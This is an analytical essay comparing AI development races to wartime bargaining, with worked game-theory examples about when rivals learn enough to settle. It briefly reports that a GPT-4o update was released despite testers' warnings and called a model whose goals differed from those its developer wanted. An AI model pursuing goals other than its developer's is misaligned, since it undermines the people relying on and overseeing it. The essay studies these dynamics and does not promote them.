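OpenAI releases a series of steadily more capable models and learns from each, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents AGI as one point in that series. The company argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that each release also gives society time to adapt. If progress instead came in sudden jumps, it says, developers could only practise for the decisive moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says it was thinking that way when it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

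Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later helped write OpenAI's 2022 account, disputed this history in March 2025, TechCrunch reported. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so its caution had been part of iterative deployment from the start. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof onto people with safety concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted.

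The GPT-4o update fits that worry, since OpenAI's expert testers had warned it and it set the warning aside for lack of firmer evidence. Steven Adler, another author of the 2022 account, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. Learning from releases works only if the developer acts on what it learns, and competition gives it a reason to delay.

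OpenAI's argument also assumes a gradual takeoff. In a sudden one, the lessons from one release might not apply to the next. The GPT-4o case went fairly well because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. It couldn't have recalled a model whose weights the public had downloaded, or a dangerous recipe that someone already had. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before people know what it will do.

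## How fighting brings rivals' expectations together

Developers learn some things about AI only by releasing it, which sometimes harms other people. States at war learn in a similar but far more destructive way, because each battle gives both sides evidence about who would win if they kept fighting. Political scientists have modeled when this evidence leads to a settlement and how much fighting it takes.

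### War as bargaining

In Fearon's example of two people dividing $100, war is a lottery in which nobody can negotiate once it starts and the winner is decided by chance. The political scientist Harrison Wagner objected to this in *Bargaining and War* (2000). According to Wikisum's *Wagner*, graduate students' notes on the article, he thought the lottery could mean two things. It could mean a purely military contest that lasts until one state can't fight any more. But most wars end in a settlement before either side collapses, as Slantchev (2003) notes in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, and states deciding whether to fight know they can settle later. Or the lottery could cover every way the war might end, including a settlement. In that case the model assumes the result of the bargaining it is supposed to explain.

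Wagner treated war as bargaining that continues while the armies fight. He traced the idea to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who distinguished "absolute war", a fight to the finish, from real wars, in which the threat of such a fight pushes the two sides towards a deal. If the two sides can bargain throughout, something must change during the war to make them accept terms they had refused before it, and in most later models the change is that they learn new information.

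### Learning from battles and refusals

Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) presents one of the main models of this kind. One side makes an offer without knowing how strong its opponent is. If the opponent accepts, the war ends. If it refuses, they fight, and either side may collapse. If neither does, the first side makes another offer, and so on.

Powell allowed for many degrees of strength. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) uses nearly the same model with only two kinds of opponent, weak and strong, which makes it simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose a government is fighting rebels who hold a region but can't overthrow the government. The rebels know whether they are strong or weak, and the government doesn't. In each battle, strong rebels collapse with probability k = 0.1 and weak rebels with probability k' = 0.3.

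Each battle that the rebels survive is evidence that they are strong. After r battles without a collapse, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that they are strong by

((1 − k)/(1 − k'))<sup>r</sup>

After three battles, the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.7)<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.1. A government that initially gave the rebels a 25% chance of being strong would now give them a 41% chance. The government therefore learns slowly from battles alone, at least when the battles are this indecisive.

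The government also learns from the rebels' answers. Suppose the region is worth 100, each battle costs the government 10, and the rebels gain 6 from holding the region through each battle. Weak rebels would last 3.3 battles on average, so fighting to the end is worth 20 to them. Strong rebels would last ten, so fighting to the end is worth 60 to them, and they refuse any offer below that.

The government could ensure peace by offering 60 immediately, but it would concede more than necessary if the rebels were weak, so it does better to start low. Weak rebels who expect an offer of 60 after the next battle will take 48 now, because holding out would bring them 6 plus a 70% chance of 60, which is also worth 48. By the same reasoning, they would take 39.6 one round earlier. The offers have to rise to give weak rebels a reason to settle early.

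If weak rebels always accepted the first offer, a refusal would prove that the rebels were strong, and the government would raise its offer to 60 at once. Weak rebels would then be better off refusing. So in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, they sometimes accept and sometimes hold out. Fearon and Jin's formulas give this sequence for a government that starts out 75% sure the rebels are weak:

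| Offer | Government's estimate that the rebels are weak | Chance that weak rebels accept |
|---|---|---|
| 29.6 | 75% | 54% |
| 33.7 | 52% | 24% |
| 39.6 | 39% | 32% |
| 48 | 25% | 100% |
| 60 | 0% | none left |

The war lasts at most four battles. The odds that the rebels are strong rise by a factor of 2.2 when they refuse the first offer, but by a factor of only 1.3 when they survive the first battle. But the government can learn from the refusal only because a battle follows it. If rebels could refuse without risk, weak ones would always refuse.

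### Uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about power

Powell's central result is that the amount of fighting depends on what the side making offers doesn't know. It may be unsure how much its opponent minds the losses and expense of war, or unsure of the distribution of power, meaning how likely each side is to win.

Suppose both sides agree on who would win, and the government is unsure only about how much fighting would hurt the rebels. If it can make offers quickly, hardly any fighting happens. The government would like to make a low offer and stick to it, but after a refusal it would always rather make a slightly better offer than fight. The rebels expect this and wait, so the government gains nothing by starting low and immediately offers nearly enough to satisfy the toughest rebels. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling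 a durable product can't keep its price high if buyers know it will soon lower it. In Powell's version, the chance of any battle approaches zero as the number of offers the government can make before the first battle grows.

Quick offers don't solve the problem when the government is unsure how powerful the rebels are. In the example, strong rebels would accept 60, leaving the government with 40. But the government expects to gain about 67 by fighting weak rebels to the end, so it won't hurry to offer 60 while it thinks the rebels are likely to be weak, however quickly the two sides can talk. Powell found that this uncertainty creates a positive chance of at least one battle unless the government immediately offers enough to satisfy the strongest possible opponent. In the example, it would do so only if it put the chance of weak rebels at 25% or less.

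Fearon and Jin show that even slight uncertainty about power can make a war last much longer. In one of their examples, the two kinds of rebel differ only in their costs, and the war lasts at most three months with monthly offers and at most three days with daily offers. They then change the example so that, if the war ends in a military victory, strong rebels win 51% of the time and weak ones 49%. The war can then last nine months with monthly offers and more than half a year with daily offers.

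A battle can also change the balance of power it reveals. In a model by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner (2002), each battle uses up resources that neither side can replace, so a defeat weakens an army as well as showing that it was weak. They solved the model only for wars of up to two battles, but the offers followed the same pattern as in Powell's model.

### One source that rivals can manipulate and one they can't

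In Powell's model the opponent can only accept or reject offers, but in Slantchev's the two states take turns making them. State 1 doesn't know whether state 2 is weak, moderately strong or very strong. The states fight one battle after each refusal, and the winner takes one of a fixed number of military objectives. A state that takes them all imposes its own terms.

State 1 therefore has two sources of information: State 2's behavior in negotiations and the results of battles. State 2 can manipulate only the first. It can demand a great deal to look strong, but a weak army can't win battles at will.

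State 1 has reason to trust battles less than its opponent's offers and refusals, because battles are noisy. Suppose it would win 70% of its battles against a weak opponent and 30% against a very strong one. A victory multiplies the odds that the opponent is weak rather than very strong by about 2.3, but a defeat in the next battle cancels this exactly. No run of battles can rule out either possibility, but an offer or a refusal can, because different opponents choose differently when delay is damaging.

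In Slantchev's model, war is short if both sides care enough about the future. State 1 opens with an offer that only a weak opponent would accept. After one battle, a moderately strong opponent makes an offer that state 1 accepts, while a very strong one makes a demand that it knows state 1 will refuse. After a second battle, state 1 makes an offer that any opponent would accept. Battles still affect the terms, because the side that has just won can ask for more. Slantchev thinks this explains why armies so often try to gain ground just before an armistice.

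Slantchev concludes that war stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it, which he calls the Principle of Convergence. If both put state 1's chance of victory at 60%, they can settle on terms that reflect those odds, even if they don't agree on who will win and neither has given up hope. Many earlier writers thought wars end only when one side accepts that it is losing, which is a much stricter condition.

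Slantchev's finding that states learn more from offers than from battles depends partly on his model's assumption that a state must answer each offer it refuses with a counteroffer. He acknowledges that this speeds up learning. Real governments often refuse to talk at all, perhaps because they know how much an offer would reveal. They then have to learn mainly from fighting.

### When the two sides start with different beliefs

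The wars described so far begin because one side has private information. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam instead model two states that start with different priors about who would win a war to the finish. Each battle moves one state closer to victory, and the accumulating evidence brings their estimates together until a deal is possible.

The model implies that later disputes are less likely to turn into wars if the last war was long. If one does, the longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the new one will probably be. Presumably this is because a long war gives both sides so much shared evidence that their original beliefs hardly matter.

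Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accepted that such a model can be mathematically consistent but rejected Smith and Stam's reasons for abandoning the usual assumption that the two sides start from the same beliefs. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*. Slantchev objects more specifically that the states in Smith and Stam's model learn only from battles and ignore what the other side's offers reveal. This omission matters less if neither side is hiding anything, but each still needs to know how much the other's beliefs have changed.

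Learning can also delay a deal, because each side may wait for events to change the other's mind. Muhamet Yildiz models this in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). Two parties, X and Y, want to divide a dollar. In each round, chance determines which of them may propose a split, and whoever proposes more often has more bargaining power. X expects to propose in 80% of rounds, but Y expects X to propose in only 60%. Suppose each holds its belief about as firmly as if it had watched ten rounds.

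If X proposes in m of the next ten rounds, X's estimate becomes (8 + m)/20 and Y's becomes (6 + m)/20. The gap between them falls from 20 percentage points to 10 whatever m is. But each party expects its own estimate to stay the same and the other's to move toward it, so each thinks it only has to wait. X expects to propose eight times, which would leave its own estimate at 80% and raise Y's to 70%. Y expects X to propose six times, which would leave Y's estimate at 60% and lower X's to 70%.

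Yildiz proved that the parties wait until a date they could both have calculated at the start, and then settle. That date comes when they are learning too slowly for further waiting to be worthwhile, long before they agree about the odds. If each round of delay costs 0.1% of the dollar's remaining value, X and Y will settle by round 34 at the latest, when their estimates still differ by 4.5 points. It would take almost 2,000 rounds for the gap to fall to 0.1 points, the level that Yildiz treats as negligible.

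If the rivals held their opening beliefs as firmly as if they had watched 1,000 rounds, they would settle immediately, because neither could hope to persuade the other by waiting. Yildiz had shown in an earlier paper that very optimistic parties agree at once if they are sure to stay optimistic for long enough. But Yildiz (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Optimism* that when a deadline is close, optimistic parties tend to hold out until the last moment before it.

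This seems to contradict Fearon's condition, under which a large enough gap between two estimates rules out any deal. But neither X nor Y can win the dollar by force, so each has to deal with the other in the end. A state that can win a war outright might fight on even with no hope of changing its enemy's mind. Yildiz's result about firm beliefs may therefore not hold for wars. The incentive to wait for good news probably does hold, and it gives both sides a reason to refuse a deal while they are learning fastest.

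### Why wars last so long

In many of these models the sides learn fast and settle early, but real wars can last years. Fearon and Jin report that since the Second World War, the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months and the longest about ten years. The median civil war has lasted eight years and the longest more than sixty. States also tend to declare extreme aims, stick to them regardless of battlefield results, and then suddenly start serious talks. In a study of six major wars between states, the political scientist Dan Reiter found that leaders often kept or even increased their demands after serious defeats.

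Some of the delay comes from uncertainty about power alone. In one of Fearon and Jin's examples, the government can't defeat strong rebels and would take three years on average to defeat weak ones. If it makes an offer every month, the war lasts 3.4 years on average and can last up to 8.7 years.

Another part comes from assuming, as Powell and most later writers did, that both sides keep any deal they sign. In the example of the region, the government expects to win about 67 by fighting weak rebels to the end, so it won't honour a deal that gives them more than 33. Three of the offers in the table, 33.7, 39.6 and 48, are above that limit. Rebels who accepted any of these would reveal that they were weak, and the government would go back to war.

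Even an offer below 33 may be unsafe for weak rebels to accept, because once the government knows they are weak, it may push them down to 20, the least they would take. Fearon and Jin call this a ratchet effect. Weak rebels are better off pretending to be strong and hoping to survive until the government offers 60, so neither kind of rebel accepts anything lower. The government might as well stop making serious offers and learn only from battles.

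The government will offer 60 once it thinks the chance that the rebels are weak is at most one in three. If it initially puts that chance at 75%, this takes eight battles, compared with at most four if it could bind itself to its offers. Weak rebels survive eight battles 6% of the time and strong ones 43% of the time, so the war has only a 15% chance of ending in a deal. Otherwise the government wins. Fearon and Jin also consider a case in which rebels who reveal that they are weak can count on the best terms the government would honour, about 33 here. Some of them might settle early, but a period with no serious offers would still follow.

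Fearon and Jin think their model explains stubborn war aims better than differing priors do. They argue that if each battle brought the two sides' estimates closer together, the sides should keep adjusting their demands. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the differing-priors explanation, but a weaker one to Yildiz's, where the parties refuse every deal until a certain date and then agree. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a neutral party's military analysis might help two sides that are overoptimistic, while sides that fear a concession will lead to further demands need somebody to guarantee the deal.

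Other models suggest that extra information doesn't always bring peace closer. In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman consider rebels who grow weaker as they fight. A government that has failed so far may keep fighting because it has become more hopeful about what comes next, and reducing its uncertainty at the start can make war more likely. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils consider a state that doesn't know how much of its territory the enemy wants. With only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty would be equivalent to not knowing who would win. It is worse when the two sides bargain while fighting, because the state never fully learns which kind of enemy it faces. An army that wants one province may fight just as well as one that wants the whole country, so battles would reveal little about how much it wants.

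### What the record of battles suggests

Researchers need data on individual battles to test these theories, but such data are scarce. In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) used US Army records of 379 battles from 15 twentieth-century wars. He divided the wars into 35 pairs of opponents and estimated how likely each pair was to stop fighting after each battle.

Ramsay counted the days on which the two sides had fought battles as a measure of how much they had learned. If battles gradually teach them who would win, a war should become more likely to end with each day of battle. If fighting mainly exposes bluffs, Ramsay expected the chance of peace to rise at first and fall later, because states that never wanted a war would drop out early, leaving determined opponents who have little to learn about each other's resolve.

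The results were closer to the second pattern. The chance that a war would end rose over roughly the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. It rose steeply again only in the longest wars, which Ramsay attributes to exhaustion. He also found little sign that surprising victories bring peace. The estimated chance of the war ending was about 8% after an ordinary battle and 25% after the most surprising ones, but the effect was not statistically significant.

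Ramsay thinks these results cast doubt on theories in which wars come from differing priors. The results are suggestive, but a mix of wars with different chances of ending could produce the same falling curve even if each war's chance of peace stayed constant. Suppose half of all wars have a 30% chance of ending each month and the other half have a 3% chance. In the first month the average chance is 16.5%. By the seventh month most of the wars with a 30% chance are over, and the average among those still going has dropped to 6%. Ramsay partly allowed for this by adding controls for each war and decade. The curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

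The records also cover mostly Western powers and Israel, and they leave out naval battles, including Tsushima, where Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1905. Counting days of battle is a crude way to measure learning, because a day on which two armies fight to a standstill, as both expected, counts as much as a day that overturns what they believed.

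## Whether an AI race teaches rivals as fighting does

The nearest thing to a battle in an AI race is a new generation of models. Each generation gives both sides evidence about how the race will go, so rivals who began with different expectations might come to agree closely enough to make a deal. Whether they would depends on the numbers involved and on how similar training a model is to fighting a battle.

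### A race that ends in a deal

In the earlier case, X puts its own chance of winning at 82% and Y puts X's chance at 58%. Suppose they disagree only about the returns to scale. X has more computing power, so it will win with probability 0.9 if returns are steep. If returns are shallow, extra chips help little and X's chance is 0.5. X is 80% sure that returns are steep, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Y puts the chance of steep returns at only 20%, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

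The two rivals lose a combined 10 by continuing to race, so they can agree to stop only once their estimates of X's chance of winning are within 10 points of each other. That chance differs by 40 points between the steep case and the shallow one, so their estimates of the probability that returns are steep, which start 60 points apart, must come within 25 points.

Each new generation either performs about as well as past progress predicted (on trend) or falls short. Suppose the probability of an on-trend result is 0.8 if returns are steep and 0.4 if they are shallow. An on-trend result then has a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.8 ÷ 0.4) in favour of steep returns, and a shortfall has a ratio of one third (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

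| Results so far | X's belief in steep returns | Y's belief in steep returns | Gap in points | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 | No |
| 2 on trend | 94% | 50% | 44 | No |
| 3 on trend | 97% | 67% | 30 | No |
| 4 on trend | 98.5% | 80% | 18.5 | Yes |
| 2 short | 31% | 3% | 28 | No |
| 3 short | 13% | 1% | 12 | Yes |
| 3 on trend, 2 short | 78% | 18% | 60 | No |

After four on-trend results, both sides would rather accept any deal that gives X between about 84 and 87 than keep racing. At the start, Y would have given X no more than 63. After three shortfalls, the range is about 50 to 55, although X had initially demanded at least 77. Mixed results teach them very little. After three good generations and two bad ones, they are almost exactly where they began. If returns really are steep, X and Y have a 44% chance of finding a settlement range by the fourth generation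 and a 71% chance by the sixth. If returns are shallow, the chances are 50% and 65%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The example assumes that both sides see every result, that X's chances of 0.9 and 0.5 never change, and that racing on always uses up 10, however many generations have passed. The last assumption is generous, because if the first four generations used up 4 of the 10, only 6 would be left to save, which is less than the 7.4 points that would still separate the estimates of X's chance after four on-trend results.

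The rivals must also agree on what a result means. Suppose Y believes that even with shallow returns the next few generations would come out on trend 70% of the time, because the limit lies further off. Each on-trend result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14 for Y. After four such results, Y's belief in steep returns has risen only to 30% while X's has reached 98.5%, so they are further apart than when they started. Y could reasonably believe this, as the open and capped curves showed earlier.

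Even when they agree on how to read the results, X and Y may put off a deal in the way Yildiz describes, because each expects a little more racing to move the other toward its own view. X expects the next generation to raise Y's belief from 20% to about 26%, while Y expects it to lower X's from 80% to about 72%.

### Learning about the technology rather than the rival

In the war models of Powell and Slantchev, one side knows how strong it is and the other has to find out. In an AI race, both sides can learn something from a training run that neither knew before. A rival can't bluff about a fact that it doesn't know either, and the evidence is harder to manipulate, at least when both sides see the result.

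But it also removes the faster of Slantchev's two sources of information, the rival's behaviour in negotiations. If Y rejects an offer in an AI race, X learns how firmly Y believes that returns are shallow, but not whether Y is right. AI rivals facing a question neither can yet answer must therefore rely on the slower source, the results themselves.

A battle also needs two armies, whereas one developer can train a model and let everyone else learn from it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing a system shows whether it is safe, and the other firm learns something about its own system because the two use similar technology. If the systems are similar enough and testing before release is poor, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, even when they would earn more in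 total if both released now.

Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem, where both firms may rush to release first even though nobody would learn anything from it. This can happen if tests before release are perfect, because the first to market still keeps more customers. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, use an older kind of model, where firms don't know whether a project can work at all, and likewise find that rivals may experiment too much or stop too early. How hard rivals race depends on what they hope to gain, so a race may produce far more activity than is needed to resolve the open question, or too little.

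A drawback of visible results is that they may speed up the race. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares innovation contests in which entrants could see the best solutions so far with contests, or phases of the same contest, in which they couldn't. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval, as entrants copied the leading solution and improved parts of it. Those entrants saw the solutions themselves, which reveal much more than a published test score does. Still, if rivals can learn from each other's models, they will probably build the next ones sooner, which leaves less time for the evidence to bring their views together.

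### Racing can pay for itself

Armies usually lose more by fighting than they gain during the war, whereas an AI developer can sell each generation of models while it works on the next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and if both advance equally, both earn more. Development itself is free, and the only reason to hold back is the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium, even though the firms have no disagreement for the race to settle.

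If X and Y lose 10 by racing but also gain 8 that they would give up under a deal, their net loss is 2, and their beliefs must come within 5 points of each other, instead of 25, for a deal to be possible. Getting that close takes seven on-trend results in a row, or four shortfalls. If they gain more than 10 by racing, no deal to stop is possible, even when they agree completely about who will win.

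Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race towards artificial general intelligence when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Such a race is more like a war than a profitable race is, because the firms have something to gain from stopping. Governments that develop AI mainly for security, and earn little from it, may be in a similar position.

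### How a follower reacts to the leader's success

An army that loses a battle has a reason to lower its demands, but a developer that falls behind may instead speed up. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, explains why with a model of firms that don't know how hard an innovation is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win because it is now behind. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared, which can be a reason to speed up.

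Suppose Y thinks there is a 30% chance that a new training method can work, and that if it can, Y has a 50% chance of perfecting it first. Y's overall chance of winning is then 15%. If X gets the method working, Y learns that it works. X's lead cuts Y's chance of winning from 50% to 25%, but that is still higher than 15%, so Y has more reason to invest than before. If Y had been 70% sure of the method from the start, X's success would have lowered Y's chance from 35% to 25% and discouraged it. A rival's breakthrough therefore speeds up doubters the most, and Y is the doubter in a disagreement about returns to scale.

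In September 2026, rumours about a rival's models led OpenAI to test its own. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company heard on 1 September that somebody was rumoured to have solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set its newest internal model to work on the ones still open, and about 88 hours later a group of some 10,000 AI agents had solved Navier–Stokes. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the rumours about Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

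OpenAI had another reason to try, since its new model was doing unusually well on tests. But the rumour of its rivals' success was partly wrong. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and the rumour came from that work. OpenAI had put a large effort into matching a success that its rivals hadn't had.

Even news of danger can have this effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a laboratory that can publish proof that its model has a dangerous ability. The proof makes rushing ahead look riskier to a competitor, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects. In the paper's numerical example, a competitor with no news would lose 1.4 units on average by speeding up. If laboratories had to publish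 every such finding, a warning would turn that loss into a gain of 1. The effect reverses when the leader is too far ahead to catch.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that when AI weapons prove effective in smaller wars, the great powers feel pressure to match them. It argues less confidently that the resulting arms race makes a great-power war more likely.

The best data on how firms respond come from the drug industry, and they are less alarming. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) finds that companies invest less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival reports starting an early trial there, and more after a weak rival does. This suggests that a clear leader's progress would discourage the others. But a drug company can move its money to another disease, while a government that thinks AI will decide its security has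 no comparable alternative.

### Disappointing results

Failure has a more predictable effect. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) extends Choi's idea to a race that nobody has yet won. As time passes without success, the firms grow more doubtful that the innovation is possible, spend less on it, and may drop out.

Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* shows that failure lowers firms' confidence in an innovation sooner when more rivals are pursuing it. Suppose everyone starts 50% sure that an innovation is possible, and each firm has an even chance of finding it within a year if it is. The estimate falls to 33% after a year if one firm tries and fails, and to 6% if four firms all fail. Competition therefore raises research spending at first and lowers it later. Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989, two scientists at the University of Utah announced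 that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature, and many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. Most failed, and research dwindled to a low, steady level without any agreement to stop.

Drug companies behave much as these models predict. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed drug projects in the second phase of human trials between 1997 and 2014. When a competitor abandoned a project based on the same technology, companies became 23% more likely to abandon their own. If the competitor's drug was also for the same disease, the rate more than doubled, even though the failure left them with one fewer competitor. Projects in the last phase of trials responded less to a competitor's failure, which suggests that AI developers who have already committed large sums might also be slow to give up.

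Results also change how much the rivals think the prize is worth. Suppose four on-trend generations persuade X and Y that it is worth 200 instead of 100, while racing still costs 10. The cost is then only 5% of the prize, so their beliefs must come within 12.5 points of each other before they can settle, which takes a fifth on-trend result. If a single shortfall instead persuaded them that the prize was worth 50, the cost would be 20% of it, and they could settle with a gap of up to 50 points. Their gap would be 49, so they could settle at once. An AI race is therefore more likely to end in a deal when the technology disappoints, though a deal would probably matter more when it succeeds.

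### A balance that moves while rivals measure it

A new generation of models, like a battle, can change the balance of power as well as reveal it, because the leader can use its better models to build the next ones faster. The 0.9 and 0.5 in the example would then change. Suppose that four on-trend generations extend X's lead enough to raise its chance of winning to 0.98 if returns are steep and 0.7 if they are shallow. The two estimates of X's chance are now only about 5 points apart, so a deal is easier to find. But the deal would leave Y with about 3 to 7, when it would have had 13 to 16 if X's lead hadn't grown. If Y foresees this, it has a reason to demand a deal early, or to stop X by sabotage or attack, well before the results have persuaded anyone.

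If the leader's methods are easy to copy, a race can instead close the gap, but this need not help the rivals reach a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Each generation of models may bring the rivals' expectations closer together while moving the gap out of that range.

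### When learning removes a deal

Learning helps X and Y because they disagree, but it can harm rivals who agree that they don't know. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can stop people from sharing a risk. Homeowners can insure one another against fire as long as nobody knows whose house will burn, but once they know, those whose houses are safe have no reason to pay.

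Suppose X and Y both think there is a 50% chance of steep returns. They agree that X has a 70% chance of winning, and any deal that gives Y between 25 and 35 leaves both better off than racing. If they wait until they know the answer, Y can get 5 to 15 if returns are steep or 45 to 55 if they are shallow. Y's average share is the same either way, but a party that dislikes risk would rather have a sure 30. X might prefer certainty too, but once it knows that returns are steep, it will not accept the 70 it would have accepted earlier.

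In this example some deal remains possible after the news, but in practice the loser may find its share intolerable. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty about who will win is a reason to cooperate. He lists many sources of uncertainty, from surprises in research to not knowing what the other side has stolen, and concludes that no state can justifiably be confident of victory. He thinks even the prospect of one side becoming confident of winning is dangerous, because a state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

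This argument is nearly the opposite of the case for learning by racing. It applies to leaders who recognise how little they know, and they would do best to sign a deal before the results come in. It doesn't apply to X and Y, at least one of whom is wrongly confident. New evidence would not deprive them of insurance, because each already thinks the other is asking for too much. Whether more evidence brings a deal closer depends on which kind of rivals the AI powers are. They could be both, confident about some questions and openly ignorant about others.

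### People in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online game that 338 people played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

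The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and had expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither expectation. Looking for other patterns afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9.

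The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34% in one version of the analysis, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and by 27% in another, which was not significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead took more risk.

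Theory doesn't clearly favour the title's claim either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, holds back a risky technology unless it catches up.

Players in the game also knew the rules, so they had nothing to learn about the technology, and they had no way to agree to stop. The game therefore can't show whether evidence leads rivals to settle, but it gives some reason to expect that a developer will act recklessly if a rival does.

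### How much of the analogy survives

An AI race resembles a war more in how rivals learn than in how they settle. If rivals see the same results and agreed beforehand on what those results would mean, a few model generations with clear results can resolve even a large disagreement. War also puts steady pressure on rivals to settle once they agree, because every further battle hurts them. Two companies with fast-growing sales face little of that pressure. Two governments are much more like countries at war if they spend heavily on AI, earn little from it and have just seen an expensive model disappoint, although they might simply cut their spending without signing anything.

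Nobody seems to have argued in print that an AI race leads rivals to a settlement as fighting does. *Demonstrating Restraint* comes closest, adapting games by Fearon and Powell about how states signal their intentions, but the uncertainty in its games is about how the winner would behave, not who will win. In economists' models of research races by Choi and by Malueg and Tsutsui, firms do learn by racing whether the prize is attainable, but they can only continue or drop out. A proper model of the AI case could start from Smith and Stam's model of war between states with different prior beliefs. It would have to let the rivals earn money from each round and let the prize grow or shrink with the results.

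## How the leader comes to know what its rivals can only guess

X and Y could reach a deal after four on-trend generations only because both of them saw every result. In practice, the developer that trains a model sees the result first and decides what to show. Before the training run, neither X nor Y knows how good the model will be. When the run ends, only X knows. X may then use the model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

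If X hides all four results, its belief in steep returns still rises from 80% to 98.5%, but Y's stays at 20%. X now gives itself an 89% chance of winning, while Y still gives X 58%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 24 points to 31, and a deal requires a gap of less than 10 points. If Y had seen the same four results, the gap would have shrunk to about 7 points. The race has turned an open question into X's private information, which is one of Fearon's two causes of war. Y has little reason to believe what X tells it about the results.

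### Which way a leader shades the truth

A developer looking for investors gains by exaggerating its lead, while one that wants to avoid regulation prefers its models to look safe and its progress ordinary. A developer can also benefit from exaggerating a danger if the resulting rules would hurt smaller rivals more than it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

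Deterring a rival is harder, because a boast may alarm it instead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race, but the United States sped up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons and set off no race with its rivals.

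An AI developer can't easily tell different audiences different things, because they all read the same announcements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders fix them. Ding recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If anything, Anthropic's August report on automated research understated the speed-up, since the public version was more modest about it than the private one.

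Y can't conclude from X's silence that nothing has happened. If X always wanted to look strong and could prove its results without any drawback, Y would take silence to mean that the results were bad. But X sometimes prefers to look weak, and proof may give away a secret. In Ding's model, advanced laboratories have more to lose if a warning makes a competitor speed up, so they keep quiet more often. In one numerical example, they publish 18% of their findings of dangerous abilities, while less advanced laboratories publish 28%.

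### Warnings that look like tactics

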